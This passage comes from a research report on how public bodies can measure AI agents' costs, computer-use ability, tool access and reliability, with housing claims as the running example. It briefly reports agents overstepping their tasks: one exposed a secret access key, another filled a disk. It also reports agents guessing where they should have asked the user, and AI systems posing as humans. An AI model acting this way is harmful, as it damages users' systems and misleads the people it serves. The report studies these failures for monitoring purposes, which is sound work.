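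These curves also overstate how well the agents perform, because they count a run as solved once any of its answers is correct, even if the agent later replaces that answer with a worse one. The curves can therefore never fall. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, scores dropped on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. Scores for parallel attempts have the same weakness. Splitting the HealthBench budget among ten attempts raised the score from 50% to 78%, but that assumes someone can pick out the best of the ten.

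High token use can even be a sign that an agent is stuck. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents' token use varied widely between runs and that higher use did not bring higher success. This is compatible with AISI's results. A stuck agent keeps using tokens, so the runs that use the most include many failures, even though stopping every run early would have lost some successes.

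An agent processing a housing claim can check whether the payslips add up and whether a month is missing, so a larger token budget may well reduce those errors. It has no comparable way to check whether a landlord's letter is genuine, and more tokens may only produce a longer justification for the same mistake. An office should therefore score the final decision the agent would send to the tenant, and report the two kinds of error separately.

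### The scaffold changes the score too

How well an agent performs with a given number of tokens depends partly on its scaffold. The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. The score depends on how efficiently an agent plays compared with people. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's best score as 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

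ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the history when it grows long. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The table rounds costs to the nearest thousand dollars.

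| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

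Astra scored higher and cost less at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. On the games it solved under both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. Under the Standard harness, the cheapest run had the best score. A low score at a high cost may therefore mean that the scaffold is wasting the budget.

OpenAI had described the mechanism in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had to work out each game afresh on every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and adding compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to a sixth. OpenAI had an obvious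 interest in that result, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with it.

Comparing scores across the two harnesses produces false trends. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the press, including TNW, widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. ARC Prize now publishes both results for each model, and a monitoring office could do the same. An unchanging plain scaffold lets the office compare models over time, while the best available scaffold comes closer to showing what a determined user could achieve today.

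### What to report and when to spend more

Published results often omit the information needed to interpret them. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources for the five main benchmarks and found that 69% did not state a token budget and 93% did not state a cost limit.

An office should publish the success rate, the token budget and the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose agents limited to $1 per claim decide 40% of claims correctly, agents limited to $4 decide 80% correctly, and both spend their full allowance. Each correct decision then costs $2.50 with the smaller budget and $5 with the larger. But if an official must also spend $3 worth of time checking every decision, the costs become $10 and $8.75, so the larger budget is cheaper. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks, cost per success first falls as the budget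 grows and then rises, because the extra tokens increasingly go to runs that have already failed.

Tokens and money need separate columns because prices differ by type of token. An agent's earlier text goes back into the model at every step, and suppliers charge less for this repeated, or cached, input. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that in coding tests with Kimi K3 at its lowest effort setting, cached input made up 90% of tokens but 27% of the cost. The model's output made up under 4% of tokens but more than half of the cost.

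To decide whether a larger test is worthwhile, the office can look at the end of the curve. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the limit, y(B), with the score at half the limit:

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

The result, g, is the gain to expect from ten times the budget if the slope holds. Below one percentage point, they treat the curve as nearly flat. Suppose an agent decides 70% of claims correctly within 5 million tokens and 71.5% within 10 million. Then g is about 5 points, so a budget of 100 million might bring the agent to around 76%. The larger test would not change the council's decision if it requires 95%, but it would if the concern is a fraud technique that becomes worrying at 75%. On 200 claims, though, the 1.5-point gain is only three more correct decisions, so the office should repeat the runs before trusting the slope.

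In March, AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and each cost less than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 200 claims would cost about $10,000 per model. That is affordable for a quarterly test of a few models, but not for every model and scaffold on the market.

Short runs can help an office compare models. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models, whereas the full evaluation took 535 runs of up to 50 million tokens. But the short runs could not reliably predict which new tasks a model would solve, and those tasks matter most for early warning. The office would therefore still need large computing budgets for its hardest tasks, and it would need to update them over time. MIRI's *Inference Scaling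 and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levels off at some point for models from every release period, but that the largest useful budget grows over time.

### Is the same work getting cheaper?

A result that is too expensive to be practical today may become practical if prices fall. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that inference will be a lasting economic burden because its costs recur with every use. Epoch AI replied that the burden may not last because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly.

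Estimates of how fast the price of a given level of performance falls vary widely. Epoch AI found that the price per token of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year, and that the factor for other milestones ranged from 9 to 900. But price per token can mislead when newer models use more tokens for each answer, so in *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the total cost of running a benchmark. They found that between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the newest frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

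*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the most sceptical estimate of how fast prices are falling. It adjusts the list prices of models across the market for quality, and finds that the price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval roughly 10 to 59%), with no fall in the last seven of those months. The data did not establish any decline in the price per completed task. Zhu also cites a contrary estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the cost of completing tasks has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023.

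Zhu's result does not refute Emberson and Roodman's. It relies on token counts that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, measured only once, in mid-2026, and it covers 14 of the 87 models on their cost frontier. The studies also describe different buyers. A council that needs a fixed standard and switches to the cheapest model that meets it should benefit from the steep declines in cost, while one that always moves to its supplier's latest model may see its bills rise. According to TNW, Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as Sol and 75% more per task, which implies that it uses about 30% fewer tokens per task.

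For a monitoring office, the urgency of a warning can depend on which estimate of falling costs it uses. Suppose an older model can meet the council's standard on a difficult claim, but only at a cost of $30, while a caseworker costs $25. If the model's cost falls by a factor of five in a year, the agent will cost $6. If it falls by 40%, the agent will cost $18, and if it does not fall, the caseworker remains cheaper. The office can find out which estimate holds in its own field by keeping the test claims private and rerunning older models on them every few months, at current prices and with the latest scaffolds.

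## What can agents see, operate and change?

A monitoring office needs to measure how well agents operate software, as well as their time horizons and costs. It should separately record which tools developers have built for them, because an agent that makes frequent mistakes may have a tool that sends money, while a far better one may only be able to reach a council's income records through the screens that caseworkers use.

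### Testing an agent at the screen

Computer-use tests measure how well an agent uses such screens. The test software gives the model a goal and an image of the screen. The model outputs a command, such as to click a certain point or type a name, and the software carries it out and returns a new image. The model has to interpret the image correctly and give precise commands. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites a smartphone agent that could identify the right button and still fail because it got the position slightly wrong.

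An early test of this kind, *OSWorld*, has 369 tasks. At its launch, people completed about 72% of them and the best model completed 12%. By August 2026, the leading system had reached 90.2% on the test's verified version, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). But the typical task takes a person only about two minutes.

The XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong therefore built a harder test, described in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. They use ordinary desktop programs and copies of online services, including portals for insurance claims and visa applications. In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It must follow the rules in a PDF, pick the right amount out of messy receipts, check emails and a bank account, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email can arrive halfway through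 and change the claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user. Another model plays the user, working from a fixed set of facts.

A housing claim involves much the same work. The test's main weakness as a guide to professional work is that a small group of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks after learning each field from tutorials, documentation and experiments with the software.

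When the agent stops, the scoring software checks the state of the computer against a set of checkpoints, on average 27 per task. According to Epoch AI, the full completion score is the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints passed. The two scores can differ widely. If checkpoints were independent, an agent that passed 95% of them would fully complete only about a quarter of its tasks, since 0.95^27 is about 0.25.

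The table shows some of the June 2026 results, with a limit of 500 steps per task. A step is one look at the screen followed by one or more actions. The last column is the cost per task divided by the completion rate.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Cost per task | Cost per full completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 | $185 |
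| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 | $269 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | $52 |

MiniMax M3 probably completed only the easiest tasks, so its low cost per completed task may not hold for the rest. For a council, the strict score is the safer guide when nobody will check the agent's work. A caseworker might still save time by finishing a claim that an agent has partly completed, but the partial score does not show which parts are wrong.

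Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks shorter than 45 minutes, and none of those longer than 163 minutes. Their 50% time horizon on this test must therefore be below 45 minutes, whereas the older Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks. Strict scoring probably explains some of that gap, but METR also expects horizons to differ widely between kinds of work.

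The agents usually failed because they forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, or skipped the final check. They rarely failed because they could not click or write code. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. In a housing office, an agent like this might fill in a missing month's income with a plausible number.

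Some agents also caused damage while working. The lab describes one that uploaded a software project as asked but exposed a secret access key stored in the project's files. Another detected that the computer had about 398 MB of free disk space but still downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk. A monitoring office should count such side effects separately, since an agent can cause them even when it completes the task.

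### GPT-6 Astra and later results

OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 for GPT-6 Astra. This is not directly comparable with the June record, which is less than a third as high, because the two scores measure different things. Steel.dev, a company that tracks computer-use results, lists Astra's figure as a partial score on a subset of tasks that run offline. The closest June figure is the 54.8% partial score of Claude Opus 4.8, although it covers a different set of tasks.

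OpenAI's figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, supports this reading. OpenAI gives Sol 65.7%, which is close to the 62.7% for partial credit on the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page and far from the 27.3% for full completion. OpenAI also reports that Astra needs about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75, though these times come from simulations.

In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5 topped Snorkel AI's leaderboard, fully completing 44.3% of tasks, with a partial score of 77.7%. A second entry for the same model at the same effort setting lists 31.4% and 68.3%, and the leaderboard doesn't explain the difference. Neither completion rate matches a whole number of tasks out of 108, so the two runs may have covered slightly different sets of tasks. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 has 39.3% on Snorkel AI's leaderboard and 32.0% on Steel.dev's. Steel.dev warns that its entries use different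 test releases, step limits and graders.

The best agents have clearly improved since June, when they completed about a fifth of the tasks. They now complete between 31% and 44%, and the published entries don't allow a more precise estimate. Snorkel AI lists no result for Astra. To get a dependable trend, an office would have to run each new model itself on one fixed release of the test.

The council would also have to decide whether agents may work through the screen, through code and direct connections, or both. In the June runs, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on writing code, calling software directly or handling files, and it did worse when a constraint was visible only on the screen. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a scaffold that combines mouse and keyboard with typed commands. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) gave agents purpose-built tools alongside the screen, which raised accuracy and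 reduced the number of steps for most models. A council could run its test claims once through the caseworkers' screens and once through a direct connection to the records system. The difference in failure rates would show how many of the agent's failures come from the council's own software.

### Forms, phone calls and identities

Tenants send photographs of payslips, telephone the council and show identity documents. A test based on typed text covers none of this.

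Errors in reading a scanned form can be hard to notice later. If an agent reads a weekly wage of £318 as £378, every later step can be correct and the household still gets the wrong amount. An office should test how accurately the agent reads each field, and include crumpled, dark and handwritten documents. The OSWorld 2.0 results suggest that a general score is a poor substitute for such a test. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score overall, but on tasks that required visual precision GPT-5.5 scored 51.2% and Opus 4.7 scored 43.9%. Those tasks include rebuilding technical designs, so even these scores are weak evidence of how well an agent reads payslips.

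Speech needs a separate test because the OSWorld 2.0 agents received only images of the screen. Callers have different accents, interrupt, and read out reference numbers over bad lines. An office could ask volunteers to phone the agent with facts the office already knows, then count how many the agent records correctly. It could report results separately for groups of callers who already find the service hard to use.

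In *How are AI agents used?*, a study from AISI and the University of Oxford, Stein (2026) warns that agents that can browse and make phone calls could flood government websites or emergency lines designed for people, but describes such large-scale effects as mostly theoretical so far. A housing office could watch for them cheaply by recording unusual growth in call volumes and near-identical requests, without identifying each caller.

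Identity checks often rely on evidence that used to be hard to fake, such as a photograph of a document or a familiar voice. Stein's classification of agent tools has a category for authentication, which includes logging in and solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. A council that blocked every agent would be unfair to a tenant who legitimately uses one to fill in a long form. The council needs to know who the tenant is and whether they authorised the agent. Stein points to proposals for agent IDs that would make agents recognisable. In the meantime, an office could test its own checks with synthetic documents and voices, and report how many false applicants the checks accepted and how many genuine ones they rejected.

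Impersonation can also target the tenant, for example when a caller claims to be from the council and asks for bank details. A useful test would be to ask AI systems, in writing and by voice, whether they are human, first with their normal settings and then after instructing them to pose as a person. Testers should report the written and voice results separately, because a system that admits to being an AI in writing may not do so in speech.

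Even a perfect result would offer little protection against a criminal who uses a different model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that small open-source models, once trained to persuade, could rival larger, more expensive ones at changing people's political views. If the same is true of scams, a fraudster would not need a frontier model.

### Counting the tools that exist

Stein examined 177,436 tools to see what developers are connecting AI agents to, which a computer-use test cannot show. The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software, released in November 2024.

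An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools, each with a name and a short description. A council's server might offer a tool called "read_income_record" and another called "send_letter". The scaffold shows the model these descriptions, and the server runs whichever tool the model calls. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all support MCP, so a developer can write one server for many agents. Many developers publish their servers, so a government can see what they are building without asking a company for access.

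Stein collected servers from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers. The GitHub search looked for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, which users give to projects they like. Stein also checked two well-known lists to make sure no prominent server was missing. This produced 73,338 candidates. Stein then removed duplicates and unstarred projects, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to discard those that were not working servers, and kept only servers that described their tools clearly, which left 19,388.

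The same model then sorted the tools into three classes, following a scheme from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation:

- Perception tools read or look things up, such as a tool that opens an income record.
- Reasoning tools analyse or plan, such as a calculator.
- Action tools change something outside the agent, such as a tool that edits a file or sends a payment.

It also separated narrow tools, which work with one defined service, from general-purpose tools, which can control a browser or a whole computer.

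To estimate the stakes, Stein matched each tool to one of about 18,800 work tasks in O*NET, a US government database, and used the task to link the tool to an occupation. Workers surveyed for O*NET rate how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's finances and reputation, on a scale of 0 to 100. Stein treated scores above 75 as high stakes and scores from 50 to 75 as medium. Because the score applies to the whole occupation, a tool that sorts medical images counts as high stakes even though it cannot prescribe anything.

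People with advanced degrees in machine learning checked samples of the model's classifications. They agreed with the model on 81% of tools, which were classified as perception, reasoning or action, but on only 72% of servers, which were classified as narrow or general purpose. Much of that 72% could be chance, since there were only two options. Corrected for chance, agreement was about 0.7 for tools and 0.3 for servers, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect agreement.

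Finally, Stein collected monthly download counts from NPM and PyPI, two services that distribute software packages, but only 3,854 of the servers had them. Each download counted as one use of every tool on the server. One download of a browser server with 15 action tools and five perception tools therefore adds 15 to the action total and five to the perception total, even if the agent only ever reads pages.

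### What the counts show

The published accounts of the study give slightly different figures. The table compares Stein's paper with *How are AI Agents used?*, AISI's shorter summary.

| Measure | Stein's paper | AISI's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% to 65% in 16 months | 24% to 65% in 16 months |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% to 50% | 41% to 50% |
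| Servers with payment tools | 47 (January 2025) to 1,578 (February 2026) | 46 (January 2025) to over 1,200 (January 2026) |
| New servers with signs of AI help | 6% (January 2025) to 62% (February 2026) | 6% (January 2025) to 55% (January 2026) |

Most of the difference in the last two rows comes from the extra month. For action tools, 27% is the better starting figure to cite because it appears in the paper's abstract, results and conclusion.

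The large rise in action tools reflects a few popular servers more than the whole collection. Only 36% of the published tools are action tools, and about half are perception tools. Thirteen servers account for 79% of the NPM downloads, so one very popular browser tool, or one misclassified server, could shift the trend. Stein also recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 or February 2026, so a server that later gained the ability to edit files would appear to have had it from the start. An office repeating the exercise should save the tool lists every month and recalculate the trend without the most downloaded servers.

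General-purpose tools are particularly hard to monitor. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, attributes the popularity of browsing tools partly to the many services that offer software no usable direct connection. An agent may therefore use a browser tool to reach a benefits portal while someone else uses the same tool to read the news, and download counts do not separate the two uses. Stein found that 94% of general-purpose downloads were of tools that can act.

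The payment figures need careful reading too. Stein describes the 1,578 servers as able to execute payments, but labels the underlying chart as showing servers with any payment tools. The study's scale for payments runs from 0 to 4:

| Level | What the server allows |
|---|---|
| 0 | No payment functions |
| 1 | Viewing invoices or past payments |
| 2 | Creating a payment request or link |
| 3 | Paying through a company such as Stripe or PayPal |
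| 4 | Paying directly, for example in cryptocurrency |

A server at level 1 poses much less risk than one at level 4, so an office should publish the levels separately. The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold between January 2025 and February 2026, while the number of public tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold. The comparison is rough because one count is of servers and the other of tools, but it suggests that payment tools grew about as fast as the rest of the market. Payment tools matter because their transactions can be irreversible, especially in cryptocurrency, and because people cannot delegate payments to agents without them.

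Software and other IT work accounted for 67% of tools and 90% of server downloads. Most action tools served medium-stakes occupations, but finance had more high-stakes action tools than expected from the general pattern. Stein also found high-stakes servers outside finance, for managing medication, filing taxes, navigating drones and producing legal documents.

Stein looked for AI help in building the servers by searching each project's first month for traces such as a coding agent listed as co-author or a settings file for one. In a check of 197 projects, a commercial detector classified the documentation of 85 as AI-written, and Stein's method had flagged only 24 of those. The true share of servers built with AI is therefore probably higher than 62%. The rise since January 2025 is less certain, because coding agents may also have become more likely to leave such traces.

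### The finance servers and the Bank of England

In its trends report, AISI classified over 1,000 finance-focused MCP servers on a five-level scale by how much autonomy they give an agent. From December 2024 to July 2025, a growing share of each month's new servers were at levels 4 and 5, meaning they can carry out transactions as well as read and analyse data. That share rose most sharply between June and July 2025.

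Unlike a total, this measure shows whether the mix of new servers is changing, which can happen even when every type is growing. But the analysis ends after eight months, and its levels differ from those in Stein's payment scale, so an office should not join the two into one series. AISI also relied on publishers' descriptions of their servers and did not check whether the servers could do what was described. A developer may advertise automatic trading that does not work. An office could install a random sample of servers in a test environment, with fake accounts, and report how many work as described.

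The later study was part of a collaboration between AISI and the Bank of England, whose staff helped make the monitor useful for anticipating where agents will be deployed. Financial authorities want to know how agents are changing payments and whether they might make riskier transactions easier. Stein suggests using the tool counts to decide which firms to interview and which usage data to request. The project therefore had specific users, which Whittlestone and Clark had advised any pilot to identify first.

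Public tools can appear well before similar mainstream products. A volunteer published a Google Calendar server on GitHub in December 2024, while Anthropic added a built-in calendar tool to its chatbot in April 2025 and OpenAI did the same in August. A lead of four to eight months would be useful to a regulator, but Stein chose this example in hindsight, and nobody has counted how many published tools were never followed by a mainstream product.

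### What public tools leave out

Companies often connect agents to their own systems with MCP servers they never publish. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, reports that internal use of MCP servers exceeds public use. A bank could give an agent access to its payment system, and this would not appear in Stein's data. Download counts also exclude servers that run remotely and tools already built into chatbots. A developer who installs the same package on ten test machines may be counted ten times.

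The location data are even more limited. They cover 528 servers with action tools and are based on the internet addresses of those who downloaded the packages from PyPI, whose users are mostly Western. About half of the downloads came from the United States and a fifth from Western Europe. A British official could learn little from this about agents in British councils.

In May 2026 the AI developer Cohere collected 696,291 tools from 123,069 public servers in seven directories, but only 2.6% of the tools could carry out a recorded work task from start to finish (*Automation's Early Footprint*, 2026). Many of the others handled a fragment of a task, such as one step in maintaining a computer system. Cohere found no tools that could complete a whole task for 419 of 923 occupations. Its total is four times Stein's, but the difference does not measure growth since February because Cohere used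 different sources and filters.

Cohere's standard is strict, because an agent can combine several partial tools to finish a job. Even so, its result shows that the total number of tools is a poor measure of automation. A housing office would learn more from knowing whether tools exist for every step of a claim, from opening the application to paying the rent, than from a worldwide count of 700,000 tools.

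### Adding data from platforms and banks

Companies that run agents can see whether an agent called a tool, whether the call worked and whether a person approved it first. Stein rates this data as the best source for wide and precise coverage if the companies agree to share it, but warns that they probably do not see the highest-stakes uses. Interviews and surveys can cover private tools inside regulated firms, although the results may arrive months or years later. Public tool counts are most useful early, when officials do not yet know what to ask.

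Banks see payments directly. Stein proposes tracking the share of all transactions that agents make, whether those transactions cluster in certain markets or at certain times, and whether many agents act alike. A bank cannot produce these figures if an agent logs in as the customer, because the payment then looks like one the customer made. Payment firms would first need a way to mark transactions that an agent started, perhaps with an agent ID.

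The office could then compare monthly totals without collecting anyone's name. Suppose agent platforms record 200,000 successful calls to payment tools and banks record 150,000 marked payments from the same services. The other 50,000 might be payments the banks refused, test transactions, or unmarked payments, and the office would know which firms to ask. It should also request the amounts, the share that a person approved, and the number that customers disputed. Unlike a count of servers, those figures would show whether agents are paying rent or buying test tokens.

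Stein expects tool counts to stop working as a monitoring method if agents write their own tools as needed, and to reveal less about particular sectors as general-purpose tools spread. Governments could partly make up for this by monitoring published "skills", which are written workflows for combining tools to do a specific job. A skill for filling in housing applications would be visible even if the agent used only a browser.

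## How reliable are AI systems in the work public institutions do?

Suppose two AI agents each decide 90% of housing claims correctly. The first gets almost every claim from self-employed tenants wrong and the rest right, so the council can give those claims to a caseworker and leave the others to the agent. The second makes mistakes with no clear pattern, so the council has to check every decision to find them.

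Average accuracy hides this difference, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out. It also counts a formatting slip and a deleted file as one failure each. The paper argues that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but is unacceptable where its output takes effect without review.

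### The parts of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues draw on aviation, nuclear power and other fields with strict safety rules. They divide reliability into four parts and measure each separately from accuracy.

**Consistency** is whether repeated runs of the same task give the same result. They run each task five times and calculate

C = (1/T) Σ (2p − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks and p is the share of runs on a task that succeed. A task the agent always or never completes contributes 1, while one it completes in four runs out of five contributes 0.36. Results can vary even when a model's randomness setting is zero, partly because the supplier's computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are.

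**Robustness** is the share of a system's accuracy that remains after a change that should not matter, such as rewording the request or renaming a field in a database. If an agent correctly decides 90% of tenants' claims in their original wording and 72% after someone rewords them, its robustness to rewording is 72/90, or 0.8.

**Calibration** is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If an agent is well calibrated, about a fifth of the claims on which it reports 80% confidence will be wrong. But an agent that reports 90% confidence on every claim and is right 90% of the time is also calibrated, and its confidence doesn't show which claims to check. Rabanser and colleagues also measure discrimination, which is how often a correct result carries higher confidence than an incorrect one. Stated confidence can also be too low. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026),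 agents passed 93% of runs on a test of reproducing published research, but their average stated confidence was 32.1%. A council that sent every low-confidence claim to a caseworker would save little work with such agents.

**Severity** is how much harm the errors do. Rabanser and colleagues give each rule violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and multiply the average weight by how often violations occur. They keep the result out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide a rare disaster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most agent failures as benign and some as catastrophic.

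Rare, severe errors are also hard to test for. If an agent makes no severe errors on 200 claims, its true rate of severe errors could still be about 1.5%, because an agent with that rate would have about a 5% chance of the same result (0.985^200). At that rate, it would make about 15,000 severe errors in a million claims. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, an office would need to test about 30,000 claims without finding a severe error.

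### One success in k attempts, or k successes in a row

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

- the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k
- the chance of success in all k attempts is p^k

A system that succeeds on 95% of attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight tries. The chance that it succeeds all eight times is only about 66% (0.95^8), so roughly one in three batches of eight contains a failure. A fraudster who can discard failures needs only one success, but a housing office has to get every claim right.

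Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured how often and how consistently AI models completed 507 simulated business tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted each task 20 times, and an attempt counted as a success only if it left the records in the right state without unwanted changes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts but completed only 47.5% of tasks all 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, completed 89% of tasks at least once and 11% all 20 times. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft or had interned there.

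These results also show that the independence assumption can be badly wrong. If every task had been equally hard for Opus 5 and its attempts independent, it would have succeeded 20 times in a row on about 0.03% of tasks. It did far better because its successes were concentrated on some tasks and its failures on others. For the same reason, retrying a failed task helps less than the formula predicts. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for one model on 87 tasks with five runs each. The model passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 in all five runs, so a single-run benchmark could have counted any of those 24 as a success.

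### When one model decides a million cases

Errors can also be linked across different cases. Suppose one model decides a million claims with an expected error rate of 1%. If the errors are independent, the number of wrong decisions will almost always fall between 9,800 and 10,200. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is

n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) ρ]

where n is the number of claims and p is now the error rate. With independent errors, the standard deviation is about 100. A correlation of just 0.001 raises it to about 3,100, and 0.01 raises it to about 10,000, as large as the expected number of errors.

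Errors can be correlated across claims because the same model processes every claim with the same instructions. If the model misreads a rule about student income, it may misjudge every student's claim in the same way. Caseworkers misread rules too, but they seldom all make the same mistake at once unless their guidance is wrong.

Most of the errors clustered in one case in a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health tool for consumers. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) found that the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies. Of those 33, 28 concerned the same asthma attack.

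An individual tenant faces the same 1% risk whether or not the errors are linked. For the state, linked errors mean that one group loses its housing support, the appeals all arrive together, and rechecking a case with the same model will probably repeat the mistake. A random audit can easily miss the problem, because if students submit 1% of claims, an audit of 500 files will contain only about five of theirs. An office should therefore test each important group of claims separately. One advantage of linked errors is that a single correction may fix them all once somebody finds the cause, and the council can then work out whom to compensate.

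### Has reliability risen as fast as capability?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of 165 research and file-handling tasks, and on 26 customer-service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. Accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke rules less often. Consistency barely improved, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

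McFadyen and colleagues report more favourable results. On five of six benchmarks, newer models solved the tasks they were capable of solving more often across repeated runs than older ones did. The exception was HealthBench, where extra computing had also barely helped.

The two findings are compatible because the studies measure different things. Rabanser and colleagues' formula rates an agent that never solves a hard task as perfectly consistent, and the agent's score falls when it starts to solve the task half the time. McFadyen and colleagues look only at tasks a model solved in at least two runs, and their generous scoring accepts any correct answer in a run. METR's finding that the 50% and 80% time horizons have followed similar trends also suggests that dependable success is growing. But Rabanser and colleagues' direct comparison suggests that reliability has lagged behind accuracy,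 at least on the two benchmarks they used. A public service would learn most from a third measure, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly every time.

Measured robustness depends heavily on how harsh the test is. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well with failed tools and changed data formats, but rewording still caused problems for many of them. They warned that their tests covered only some of the disturbances an agent meets in practice. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared ordinary tasks with versions of the same tasks that contained added hazards. The success rate of the five strongest models fell from 92.9% on the ordinary tasks to 46.3% on the hazardous ones. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 93% of the ordinary tasks in one attempt, but only 44% of the hazardous versions even when the best of four attempts counted. GPT-6 Astra ranked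 fifth on the ordinary tasks but first on the hazardous ones, so a council that tested agents only on ordinary tasks might choose the wrong one.

### Health advice

The best trials are in health, and they show how much the result depends on who uses the system. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name the likely conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one AI model, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search.

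When given the full scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly worse than the control group. They chose the right action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out necessary information. Wording also affected the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

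The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all several generations old, so these percentages may not hold for current ones. The method still matters, because performance on exam questions and with simulated patients did not predict how real people would fare. Li and colleagues' results also warrant caution for this reason, since their simulated customers were cooperative and never changed their aims.

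Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a more recent product. They wrote 60 short cases, varied details such as the patient's race and sex, and compared the tool's 960 responses with the urgency levels three doctors had assigned. The 52% failure rate on emergencies is a poor estimate for emergencies in general, because the main test included only two, asthma and a complication of diabetes. In another 128 responses about stroke and three other classic emergencies, the tool never recommended too little urgency.

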